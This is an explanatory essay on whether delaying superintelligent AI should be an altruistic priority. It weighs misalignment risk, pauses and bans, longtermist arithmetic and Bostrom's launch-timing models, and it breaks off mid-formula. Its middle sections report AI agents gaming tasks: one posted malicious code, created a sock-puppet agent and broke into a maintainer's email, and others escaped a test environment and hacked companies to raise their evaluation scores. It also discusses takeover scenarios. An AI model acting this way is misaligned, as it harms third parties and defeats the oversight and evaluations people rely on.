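# Delaying superintelligent AI as an altruistic priority

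## What it means to rank the delay of superintelligence

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies are racing to do so. Some researchers, including several at those companies, think it could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humans. Some people who want to do good have concluded that preventing or delaying superintelligence matters more than anything else they could work on. Others rank this work below global health, animal welfare or other work on AI, think delay would do harm, or reject such rankings.

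### The danger

Most of the fear concerns misalignment, in which an AI system has goals that its makers did not intend. Engineers create a modern AI system by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can work out from the finished numbers what the system will do in a new situation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rest much of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on this point. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recounts their analogy with evolution, which favoured creatures that survived and reproduced and ended up producing humans who crave ice cream. Training that rewards helpful answers might likewise produce a system with goals nobody had in mind.

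Milder cases of AI systems gaming their tasks already occur. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports one that Paul Christiano described in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In his example, the UK AI Security Institute was testing an agent that ran on Anthropic's model Claude, and the agent posted malicious code on the programmers' site GitHub to complete its task. When the code's maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second agent to pose as an ordinary user and argue for the change. It also broke into the maintainer's email. This is good evidence that a system trained for high scores will sometimes get them by means its makers would have forbidden, but much weaker evidence about superintelligence, whose behaviour will depend on training methods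 that may not exist yet.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of what the future could have been. The second half of the definition matters because Christiano warns about AI takeover, not specifically extinction. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but that even a takeover everybody survived would end human self-determination. So a person's p(doom), the probability they put on AI causing an existential catastrophe, is hard to interpret until they say whether they mean extinction or something broader.

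### Forms of delay

Delay covers any postponement of superintelligence, and the proposals differ in what would stop and for how long. Under a slowdown, work continues at a lower rate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), he recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted 14 days.

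A pause is a deliberate halt to developing or deploying the most advanced AI, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. Christiano wants a fairly narrow, conditional pause. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano thinks companies should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, which he expects to take months and possibly up to a year. He reasons that if the companies someday need to stop for safety, a rival that has already stolen their methods can carry on.

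The most far-reaching measure is a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty under which governments would monitor most high-performance AI chips worldwide and shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, which over 50,000 people signed, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. An argument for one of these measures may not support another. A company can adopt a two-week wait on its own, but the treaty requires agreement among governments that distrust each other.

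### Three questions

People who argue about whether delay should come first are often answering different questions: which problem is largest, which policy would be best, or what a particular person should do next with their money, time and skills.

A made-up example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and a disease will kill 12 million over the next twenty years. Superintelligence is by far the larger problem in expected deaths (the number of deaths times their probability), at 800 million. Now suppose a legislature can pass one of two bills. A one-year pause would cut the risk from 10% to 9%, saving 80 million lives in expectation. A law on testing and security, which delays nothing, would cut it to 8%, saving 160 million. In this case, the law on testing and security would reduce the larger problem more than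 delay would.

Finally, a nurse with $5,000 to give might be choosing between the campaign for the pause and a charity that can save one person from the disease for that sum. Leaving aside any downsides of the pause, the campaign is the better choice if her gift raises the bill's chance of passing by more than one in 80 million. If it raises the chance by one in a million, it saves 80 lives in expectation. If it raises the chance by only one in a billion, it saves 0.08 lives in expectation, and she should give to the charity even though it works on the smaller problem. Her decision depends entirely on this probability, which nobody can measure directly.

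Real disagreements divide along the same lines. In *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, the mathematician Haggstrom (2026) calls AI "the single greatest risk factor for the remainder of the 2020s", ahead of geopolitical tension and climate change. This claim is about the size of problems, and a reader could accept it and still not know whether to change jobs. Amodei also thinks the risks are serious but disagrees about policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Even the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book is restrained about priorities. Its page *Isn’t the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?* presents superintelligence as "uniquely pressing" but adds, "We aren't saying that other issues should be ignored."

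### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, usually compare problems by three factors. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability is how far the problem yields to additional effort, and neglectedness is how little effort it already receives. With suitable units the three multiply together:

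good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort ÷ extra dollar)

The middle terms cancel, leaving the marginal value of a dollar, which is the good that one more dollar does given what others already do. When the outcome is uncertain, the relevant quantity is expected value, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

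Suppose donors already spend $100 million a year on a problem that will kill 800 million people in expectation. Another $1 million raises spending by 1%. If the extra money solves one ten-thousandth of the problem, it saves 80,000 lives, at $12.50 each. If it solves one ten-billionth of the same problem, it saves less than a tenth of a life.

The method fits delay rather awkwardly. It usually favors neglected problems because it assumes diminishing returns, so that early dollars do more than later ones. But a law either passes or fails, so a campaign that is a few votes short may make better use of a dollar than a neglected one with no prospect of winning. A ranking should also count the effort opposing delay. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement cites the enormous investment in making AI more capable as a reason to consider superintelligence unusually dangerous, since nobody is investing tens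 of billions of dollars in superviruses. This seems right as a point about importance, but the same investment makes delay less tractable, because the people who made it have every reason to resist.

### From an act to its value

Delay is a remedy and not a problem, so it is simpler to evaluate acts directly:

value of an act = delay it causes × net value of each unit of delay

net value of each unit of delay = (risk removed × what is at stake) − what the delay costs

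In the earlier example, a year's pause reduced the risk by one percentage point. With 8 billion lives at stake, that is a gain of 80 million lives. But a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure diseases, and some people will die waiting for it. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would have saved a third of them, 20 million people would die because of a year's delay, and the net gain would fall to 60 million lives. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so on these numbers causing one second of delay does about as much good as saving two lives.

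If a year of delay removes only a fifth of a percentage point of risk, it saves 16 million lives but still loses 20 million, so delay is harmful. A campaigner then does more damage the better they are at causing delay. One therefore has to establish whether delay is good on net before getting enthusiastic about how much of it a person could cause.

Each term is open to dispute. What is at stake could be only the lives of people now living, or it could include everyone who might live later, which would make it vastly larger. The risk removed depends on what people do with the extra time, and the first month may be worth much more than the twelfth, so a single figure per year can only be an average. The terms may also be correlated. Governments will probably be most willing to impose a delay after a frightening accident, when companies might have become more careful anyway. Multiplying an average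 amount of delay by an average value per month would then overstate the result. The product is only the value of one act, which a person still has to compare with the alternatives, including work that makes AI safer without delaying it.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters sharply shortened their AI timelines in November 2026, mostly because of evidence from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that happening by November below 4%. They now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will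 probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows the work substantially, and they see a 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Much of this change depends on METR's rough estimate of the overall speed-up, which ranged from 1.3 to 3 times.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) summarises the positions of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of these forecasters, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thinks it more than 50% likely that runaway progress will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the probability at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving AI research on a fixed stock of computer chips, with each gain making the next one easier, or whether progress stalls. This gap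 matters less for the ranking of causes than it seems to, because going from 50% to 20% divides the expected benefit of an early delay by two and a half, whereas the nurse's $5,000 involved uncertainty by a factor of a thousand.

### Estimates of catastrophe

Estimates of catastrophe vary much more, and they concern different events. In *Paul Christiano*, Christiano told Patel (2026) that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year is nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slows down. He told an audience in Toronto that a takeover within three years at full speed is "something like a coin flip". At the same event, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that superintelligence is closer than he had believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under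 control.

Other figures are about extinction. *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, 2026) reports that a senior Anthropic researcher puts the chance of AI killing every human within the next decade at more than 10%. Yudkowsky once told a newspaper columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most capable models. This result measures support for a policy, which a researcher could favour with a p(doom) of 2% or 60%.

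Some critics think the numbers should not be used at all. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that p(doom) "isn't backed by data" and that it distracts "from what's really going on". She is right that nobody has a record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency, and a figure like 10% can sound more scientific than it is. But a donor who ignores the risk acts as if its probability were very low, and has no better data for that estimate. Kraus argues more specifically that Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what people will do before superintelligence arrives. He does not conclude that the problem can be ignored, since "even a 'small' chance of extinction is arguably too high".

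### The calls for a slowdown

Until the summer of 2026, the demand for delay came mostly from outside the leading AI companies. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies to score higher on an evaluation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

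A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the signatories wanted mechanisms for future use and did not ask for any change of pace now, so people who cite the letter as a call to slow down overstate it.

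Amodei went further, with a call for a slowdown in September and an outline for legislation on November 30. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists what he wants:

- risk assessments whenever a company begins training a frontier model or starts using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents
- mandatory outside testing, with government power to block a release or a training run
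- independent evaluators inside the companies, with roughly the access of an employee
- a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement
- limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Only the last two are forms of delay. The others could make AI safer without postponing it, although a government that used its power to block training would also cause delay. Amodei argues against going as far as a pause because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Lifland and colleagues have much the same fear of self-improving AI, but they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

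Anthropic has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, though a delay at one company may not postpone superintelligence by as long. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any legislation they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks Republicans may be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety.

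## The case from future generations

The calculations so far include only people alive today. Many people who prioritize AI risk also count everyone who could live later. On this impersonal view, the welfare of possible future people matters as much as that of people alive now, and the harm from delaying superintelligence seems trivial compared with the harm from a catastrophe.

### Astronomical waste

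The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic version of the argument in his 2003 article "Astronomical Waste", which starts as an argument for hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars. Bostrom supposes that an advanced civilisation could support ten billion people around each star, or 10²³ people at a time. If each life lasts roughly a century, each second of delay in settling those stars means more than ten trillion fewer lives. If simulated minds count as people, he puts the figure at 10²⁹ lives a second.

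This is a loss of value only if those lives would have been worth living. Bostrom thinks this is a modest assumption, since most people consider lives today worth living, and a civilisation able to settle galaxies could presumably do at least as well. He also assumes that a happy life counts the same regardless of how many other people are happy or when it is lived. Someone who is not a utilitarian but values friendship, beauty or noble character would reach the same conclusion, provided that more of these things is better.

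Bostrom argues that a utilitarian should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, even though delay loses value. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can realistically hasten or delay the settlement of space by only years or decades. If a settled universe produced about the same value every year for a billion years, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of the total, while an existential catastrophe would lose practically all of it. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would therefore gain a hundredth of the total, as much as a 10-million-year delay would lose. Bostrom's own figure is over 10 million years, because galaxies last longer than a billion years.

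The one-year pause discussed earlier, which lowered the risk by only a fifth of a percentage point, lost more lives than it saved among people now alive. But on Bostrom's figures, its benefit is as large as the loss from 2 million years of delay. On those figures, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one part in a billion.

### Strong longtermism

Bostrom addressed utilitarians and considered populations across whole galaxies. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) try to reach a similar conclusion from smaller population estimates and a wider range of moral views. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Their strong form concerns the most important decisions people face today, such as how to spend money or choose a career. They claim that in these decisions, any option that is close to the best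 overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They define the far future as beginning about 100 years after the decision.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of some decisions fade or become unpredictable long before the far future. They make an exception for decisions that can influence what they call persistent states, conditions that will probably last an extremely long time once the world enters them. Extinction is one, since humans are very unlikely to evolve again. Rule by a superintelligence might be another, because software can copy itself and need not age. If the world has not yet settled into such a state, an act that changes the chance of it settling into a bad one has an effect that lasts as long as the state does.

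Greaves and MacAskill then compare some ways to spend $100. Malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. The value of the other options depends on how many people will live in the future. The lowest estimate, 10¹⁴, is the number who would live if humanity stayed on Earth for a million years, at about ten billion lives a century. They think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, because even a tiny probability of settling the galaxy raises the average enormously.

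| $100 spent on | Lives, if 10¹⁴ are to come | Lives, if 10¹⁸ | Lives, if 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Health systems that can stop pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety research and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

Only the work on AI beats malaria nets on all three estimates, but it also has the least evidence behind it of any row in the table. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety. They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. If both figures were 0.001%, with 10¹⁴ people to come, $100 would save only 0.001 lives, fewer than if it were spent on nets. They call that combination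 unreasonable. They also say their case depends on how neglected the problem is, and when they wrote, the only major foundation focused on AI risk spent under $30 million a year on it. The field has grown much since, so the next billion dollars may well do less.

They think the same sums apply to individuals, scaled down. They imagine a philanthropist, Shivani, with $10,000 to give. If $1 billion lowers the risk of an asteroid strike by one in 120,000, her gift lowers it by one in 12 billion. A small gift might achieve less per dollar if a project needed a large sum before it achieved anything, but they expect it to achieve more, since organisations usually fund their best work first. They also imagine a graduate, Adam, who could train as a development economist or an AI safety researcher. The reasons to give to AI safety rather than poverty relief are also reasons for him to choose AI safety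 research, though his talents matter too.

The case for the nurse giving her $5,000 to AI safety depends heavily on counting future people. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, her gift would lower the risk by one in 20 billion. If 8 billion lives are at stake, that saves 0.4 lives in expectation, fewer than the one life a charity could save for the same money. If 10¹⁴ lives are at stake, it saves 5,000. A donor who thinks the risk is 10% rather than 0.1% can multiply both figures by a hundred. The gift then saves 40 lives in expectation even without future generations, so a donor with that p(doom) may not need longtermism to prefer AI safety. Whether anyone should act on a one-in-20-billion chance at all is a separate question, known as the problem of fanaticism.

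### From survival to delay

Even if survival matters more than anything else, that is a reason to delay AI only if the delay lowers the chance that the catastrophe ever happens. If the same companies take the same risk after a pause, no better prepared, the pause only postpones the catastrophe, and a year's postponement is worth almost nothing on Bostrom's scale.

If astronomical stakes justify a one-year delay that lowers existential risk by more than a billionth, they also make a delay that raises the risk by that much a terrible idea. Greaves and MacAskill worry both that a misaligned system could take over and that an authoritarian country could develop superintelligence first and use it to make its rule permanent. A pause that only the more careful developers observed might make a takeover less likely and permanent dictatorship more likely. Counting future generations makes it vastly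 more important to know which effect is larger, but it gives no evidence either way.

Other dangers also continue during a delay. Greaves and MacAskill average two estimates to get a 1 in 22,000 chance that a pandemic causes human extinction in the next hundred years, or about one in 2.2 million per year. If a safe superintelligence would have ended that danger, each year of delay reduces the future's expected value by one part in 2.2 million, about 450 times the loss from the year itself in Bostrom's argument. A pause would still be well worth it if it cut AI risk by a fifth of a percentage point, but not if it cut the risk by only one in ten million.

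The size of the future is not a reason to prefer delay to other work on AI, because it multiplies the value of a pause, alignment research and a law on testing by the same factor. Greaves and MacAskill recommend technical safety research and policies that help countries and companies cooperate. Even if their argument shows that delay does far more good than malaria nets, delay could still be the least effective way to make AI safer.

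### Whether a future run by AI would be worse

Bostrom compares a universe full of good lives with an empty one. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, objects that misaligned AI would probably not leave the universe empty. Unlike an asteroid, an AI that killed everyone could go on to build its own civilisation and settle other star systems. If the AIs in that civilisation were conscious, or had preferences that mattered morally, a utilitarian would have to count their welfare like anyone else's, and much of the value that Bostrom wanted to protect might survive.

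Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay rests on a preference for the human species, which utilitarians are supposed to reject. He compares replacement by AI to the way each generation dies and another takes over. He thinks it would be terrible for everyone now alive to be killed, but he counts that as a harm to existing people, who also stand to lose from delay if AI would have cured their diseases. He accepts that a utilitarian could argue for delay by claiming that AIs would lack consciousness or would create great suffering, but he objects that people who argue for delay seldom defend either claim.

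Critics replied online that Barnett had not shown an AI civilisation to be anywhere near as valuable as a human one. He answered that nobody has shown the reverse, and that it is better to suspend judgement than to assume the worst. The critics also pointed out that our descendants will share our genes and much of our culture, and so will probably care about many of the same things, whereas a misaligned AI might care about almost anything. Barnett thinks this exaggerates the gap, because developers train AIs on human writing. One critic valued human civilisation for its own sake. Anyone who takes that view is being coherent, but accepts Barnett's point that the case is not purely utilitarian.

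The case for delay requires the human future to be only slightly better than the AI future. If the AI future is worth half as much as the human one, removing a percentage point of takeover risk is worth 5 million years of delay instead of 10 million. Even if it is worth 99.9% as much, a percentage point is worth 10,000 years. But if the AI future were slightly better in expectation, the same calculation would favour letting AI take over. Goals that arise by accident in training seem more likely to be worthless than goals people would endorse on reflection, which is a decent reason to expect the human future to be better. This is still an argument from plausibility, and Barnett is right that calling the outcome "extinction" is no substitute for it.

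Greaves and MacAskill make use of the possibility that Barnett raises. On a person-affecting view, what matters is how existing people fare, so the absence of future people is not in itself a loss. Someone who holds this view may not care very much about extinction beyond the deaths it involves. But if the future will be full of AIs that matter morally whoever is in charge, Greaves and MacAskill think that how well those AIs live will matter on most plausible moral views. If AIs do not matter morally, a takeover that kills everyone is much more like the asteroid, and the argument again depends on the impersonal view.

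### Securing the future or improving it

In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) asked why people who care about the far future had shifted their focus from extinction to other dangers, such as a few people using AI to seize extreme power. MacAskill replied in May 2026 that AI safety is about "who we want to guide the future", since there will be a long future in any case. He estimated a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 will prevent life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars. He thinks there is a more than 50% chance that some event by then will meaningfully change how valuable the long-term future is, though fewer of these effects are predictable.

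He also thinks it more than 50% likely, and perhaps 80% or more, that the human species would survive past 2100 if humans lost control to AI. He argues that keeping people alive would take very few resources. All of current civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the resources in the solar system, so some humans would survive if even a small fraction of AIs cared slightly about keeping them. Another commenter, Tristan Katz, thought there were compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result. Everyone in this exchange is reasoning about systems that do not exist, and 80% is a lot of confidence that misaligned AIs would care enough to keep humans alive.

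Comparing 1% with 50% can also mislead, because the two events differ in size. A 50% chance of an event that changes the value of the future by a hundredth matters as much as a 0.5% chance of losing everything. MacAskill therefore needs to show that much value could be gained in futures where people survive. He tried to do so in *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), published by Forethought, the research organisation where he works.

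Here he separates Surviving, the chance of avoiding a future of almost no value, from Flourishing, the value of the future if people do avoid it. Suppose the chance of surviving this century is 80%, and the future that follows will on average be only 10% as good as it could be. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best possible outcome. Eliminating the risk would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the future as good as possible without changing the risk would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which makes the second problem 36 times larger. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

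These calculations count AI takeover as a failure to survive, even if humans and AIs live on. So MacAskill does not mean that preventing takeover is part of the model's larger problem when he says that AI safety is about who guides the future. The factor of 36 compares complete solutions to two problems that nobody can completely solve, so it does not show where to spend money. MacAskill names tractability as the best argument against his view and claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority.

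Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives some reasons for this doubt. A single company can pay for alignment research, but decisions about the rights of digital minds or who owns other planets usually require regulation, often across borders. Work on such questions also takes years to produce results, so it looks more promising if human-level AI is at least three years away. The forecasts by Lifland and colleagues suggest it may arrive sooner than that unless someone delays it.

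The same supplement contains an argument that bears more directly on delay. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best possible, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. The average future is worth 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that they live in the badly run world, so the future they save is worth only 1.9% on average. If a pause turns out to be necessary, the civilisation it saves may therefore be in poor shape for other reasons.

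These points are compatible with supporting delay. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Guive Assadi, 2026) lists international limits on AI, which would give people longer to deliberate, among the ways to improve decisions that may become permanent. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) also lists slowing the intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves AI, as a way to keep options open. On this view, a year of delay achieves only part of what it could if engineers make AI obedient but nobody decides whom it should obey.

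MacAskill and Assadi also warn against reducing existential risk regardless of what is lost in the process. In their example, a world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make every future century 5% less valuable. The world keeps 95% of its potential with the government and 99% without it, so people should refuse. If the risk were 10%, they should accept, because the world would keep only 90% without the government. A global ban on superintelligence would presumably need a powerful body to enforce it, and the ban's supporters could use the same calculation to decide how much permanent loss of freedom to accept.

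Hutchinson is more reluctant to give up the older focus on extinction. She notes that people have often tried and failed to change the world permanently, while extinction is clearly permanent. She also thinks misaligned AI is more likely than a human dictator to kill everyone, because people who seize power usually have some use for other people. But she accepts that alignment looks more promising than it did ten years ago, that the US government seems less able to restrain AI companies than she would have hoped, and that AI might allow a dictator to live forever. She now gives dangers other than extinction somewhat more weight than she used to, though she worries that she is partly following fashion. She thinks a pause would help with both kinds of danger.

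### Whether the danger ever ends

Ben Millwood, commenting on Hutchinson's post, raised a problem with treating survival as special. If humanity avoids extinction this decade but goes extinct in the next, it has gained only ten years. Preventing extinction has enormous value only if the risk later falls and stays low. The philosopher David Thorstad works out the consequences in *High risk, low reward*.

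In his simplest model, each century of civilisation has value *v* and carries the same extinction risk *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century, that is only four centuries' worth of value. If civilisation survives the present century, the value of that century plus the expected value of the future is *v*/*r*, or five centuries' worth. Removing the entire 20% risk for this century therefore gains 20% of five centuries' worth, which is one century's worth. The gain is the same at any level of risk, because when the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove but the expected future is worth less.

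The result changes completely if the risk falls after this century. The table applies the same formula, with the lower risk in every later century.

| Risk in each later century | Expected future after surviving this century, including its own value | Worth of one percentage point less risk now |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 years | 5 years |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 100 years |
| 0.01% | 1 million years | 10,000 years |
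| 0.00001% | 1 billion years | 10 million years |

Bostrom's figure appears in the last row, where the later risk is one in ten million per century. In the first row, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth five years of civilisation. With 8 billion people alive, that is 40 billion years of life, a large benefit, but one that a donor would still have to compare with other good causes. Thorstad also considers futures in which each century is better than the last. This raises the value of reducing risk, but if the risk stays at 20% per century, the value remains modest even with rapid growth.

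The fall in risk also has to come soon. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, if the risk eventually drops to 0.01%. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, the cut is worth 160 centuries. If it lasts twenty centuries, the cut is worth only three centuries, because humanity will probably die out before reaching safety anyway.

Thorstad doubts that people will become wise or rich enough to reduce the risk that far. He sets aside the possibility that AI will do it, which is the possibility that matters most here. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might control pandemics, weapons and rival AIs well enough to make civilisation safe for a very long time. If so, the arrival of superintelligence is a single enormous gamble, and improving the odds has roughly the value Bostrom claimed. But anyone who relies on this argument has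 a reason to want superintelligence eventually, because a permanent ban would leave humanity facing the other dangers indefinitely unless people found another way to end them. The argument supports a delay until the odds improve much more strongly than it supports a permanent ban.

### Futures full of suffering

Some altruists care mainly about preventing suffering and may not regard human survival as a priority. For them the worst outcome is a future with vast numbers of miserable beings, called an s-risk. An empty universe contains no suffering, so they may consider extinction much less bad than a populous dictatorship or an AI civilisation that mistreats conscious software.

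People who focus on preventing bad futures can still put AI first. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) argues that superintelligent systems would probably be better than humans at preserving themselves and their goals, so influencing those goals early could shape everything that comes later. Some of the resulting futures could contain immense suffering, so AI matters as much to people who want to prevent the worst outcomes as to those who hope for the best. Greaves and MacAskill make the related point that people who expect civilisation to do more harm than good have no reason to prevent extinction, but have strong reason to make civilisation less bad if AI will sustain a large one whatever happens.

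People who agree that AI is important can still disagree about delaying it. If a pause lowered the chance of an empty universe from 10% to 9% and left a 1% chance of a hellish future unchanged, Bostrom would consider it a great success. Someone who counts only suffering would think it achieved nothing, or that it did harm if any of the futures it saved contained some suffering. That person would strongly prefer a measure that halved the chance of the hellish future without changing the chance of extinction.

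Most people give weight to both happiness and suffering. MacAskill estimates that suffering should count four to ten times as much as happiness, but he still suspects that making good futures better is the higher priority. This is partly because he expects people to create suffering on a large scale less often than they miss chances to create happiness, and partly because s-risks are hard to reduce. Hutchinson thinks the most plausible causes of such suffering involve misaligned AI rather than humans in power. If she is right, a delay used for alignment research would serve both those who focus on happiness and those who focus on suffering, although each group would want to know which failures the research prevented.

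## The interests of people now alive

Extinction would kill everyone now alive, so people who give no weight to future generations still have a strong reason to prevent it. But delay also looks much worse on this person-affecting view, because a great many people may die during a year's wait. That loss is tiny compared with the value of a future with galaxies full of people.

### A break-even rule

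About 62 million people die each year (roughly 170,000 a day), or 0.75% of humanity. If superintelligence would have saved them all, and all lives count equally, a one-year delay must reduce the chance that everyone dies by about 0.75 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses. A one-month delay must reduce it by about 0.06 points.

Whether a delay can achieve this depends partly on how large the risk is to begin with. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, a year's delay must remove about a thirteenth of that risk, but if the chance is 1%, it must remove three-quarters. At 0.5%, a year's delay would cause more deaths than it prevented even if it made superintelligence perfectly safe.

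The rule assumes that superintelligence would eventually prevent all deaths. If it prevented only a third of them, as in the earlier example of a one-year pause, the required cut would fall to 0.25 points. A slow rollout of new treatments makes less difference than one might expect, because delaying superintelligence by a year delays the whole rollout by a year.

The rule also counts lives rather than years of life, which matters because many of the people who die this year will be old. If superintelligence cured diseases but did nothing about ageing, a typical person in this group might gain ten years, whereas the average person killed by AI would lose about forty. Counted in years of life, the required cut would be only about 0.2 points. If superintelligence could make old people young again, they would have as much to gain as anyone, and the required cut would still be 0.75 points.

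Another assumption is that superintelligence would have saved the people who die waiting, which is true only if it turned out to be safe. At a 50% risk, half of them on average would have died anyway, and the required cut in risk drops to about 0.375 percentage points. At a 10% risk, the correction is minor.

Finally, the rule counts only deaths. It leaves out the poverty and illness that superintelligence might end, and the possibility that AI would keep people alive in conditions worse than death. It also assumes that waiting does not change the other dangers people face.

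### Launching now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses a series of models to examine the same trade-off. He considers only people who already exist, whereas his 2003 article concerned everyone who might ever live. He compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether, and when, to have dangerous surgery. He objects to the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because people who decline this gamble will still die of something else.

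His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that without it the average person would live another 40 years, roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. If it is launched, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that rate a person would live another 1,400 years on average.

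If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. At exactly 97%, people can expect 42 years on average if they launch and 40 if they do not. Bostrom is talking about extinction here. He thinks the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher still, since a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everybody.

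The threshold is so high because the life superintelligence would offer is 35 times as long as an ordinary remaining life. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. So even a fairly modest medical benefit could justify a large risk, provided that people had to choose between building superintelligence now and never building it.

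### Choosing when to launch

People may be able to wait until superintelligence is safer. Bostrom's next model finds the launch date that gives people now alive the most expected years of life. Someone who waits *t* years gets the years she lives before the launch, plus 1,400 more if she is still alive when it happens and it succeeds:

expected years = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁

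The best waiting time, t*, is then

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

- p₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- m₀ is the annual death rate before launch. Bostrom uses 1/40, or 0.025, to match the 40 years of remaining life.
- m₁ is the annual death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400, or about 0.0007.
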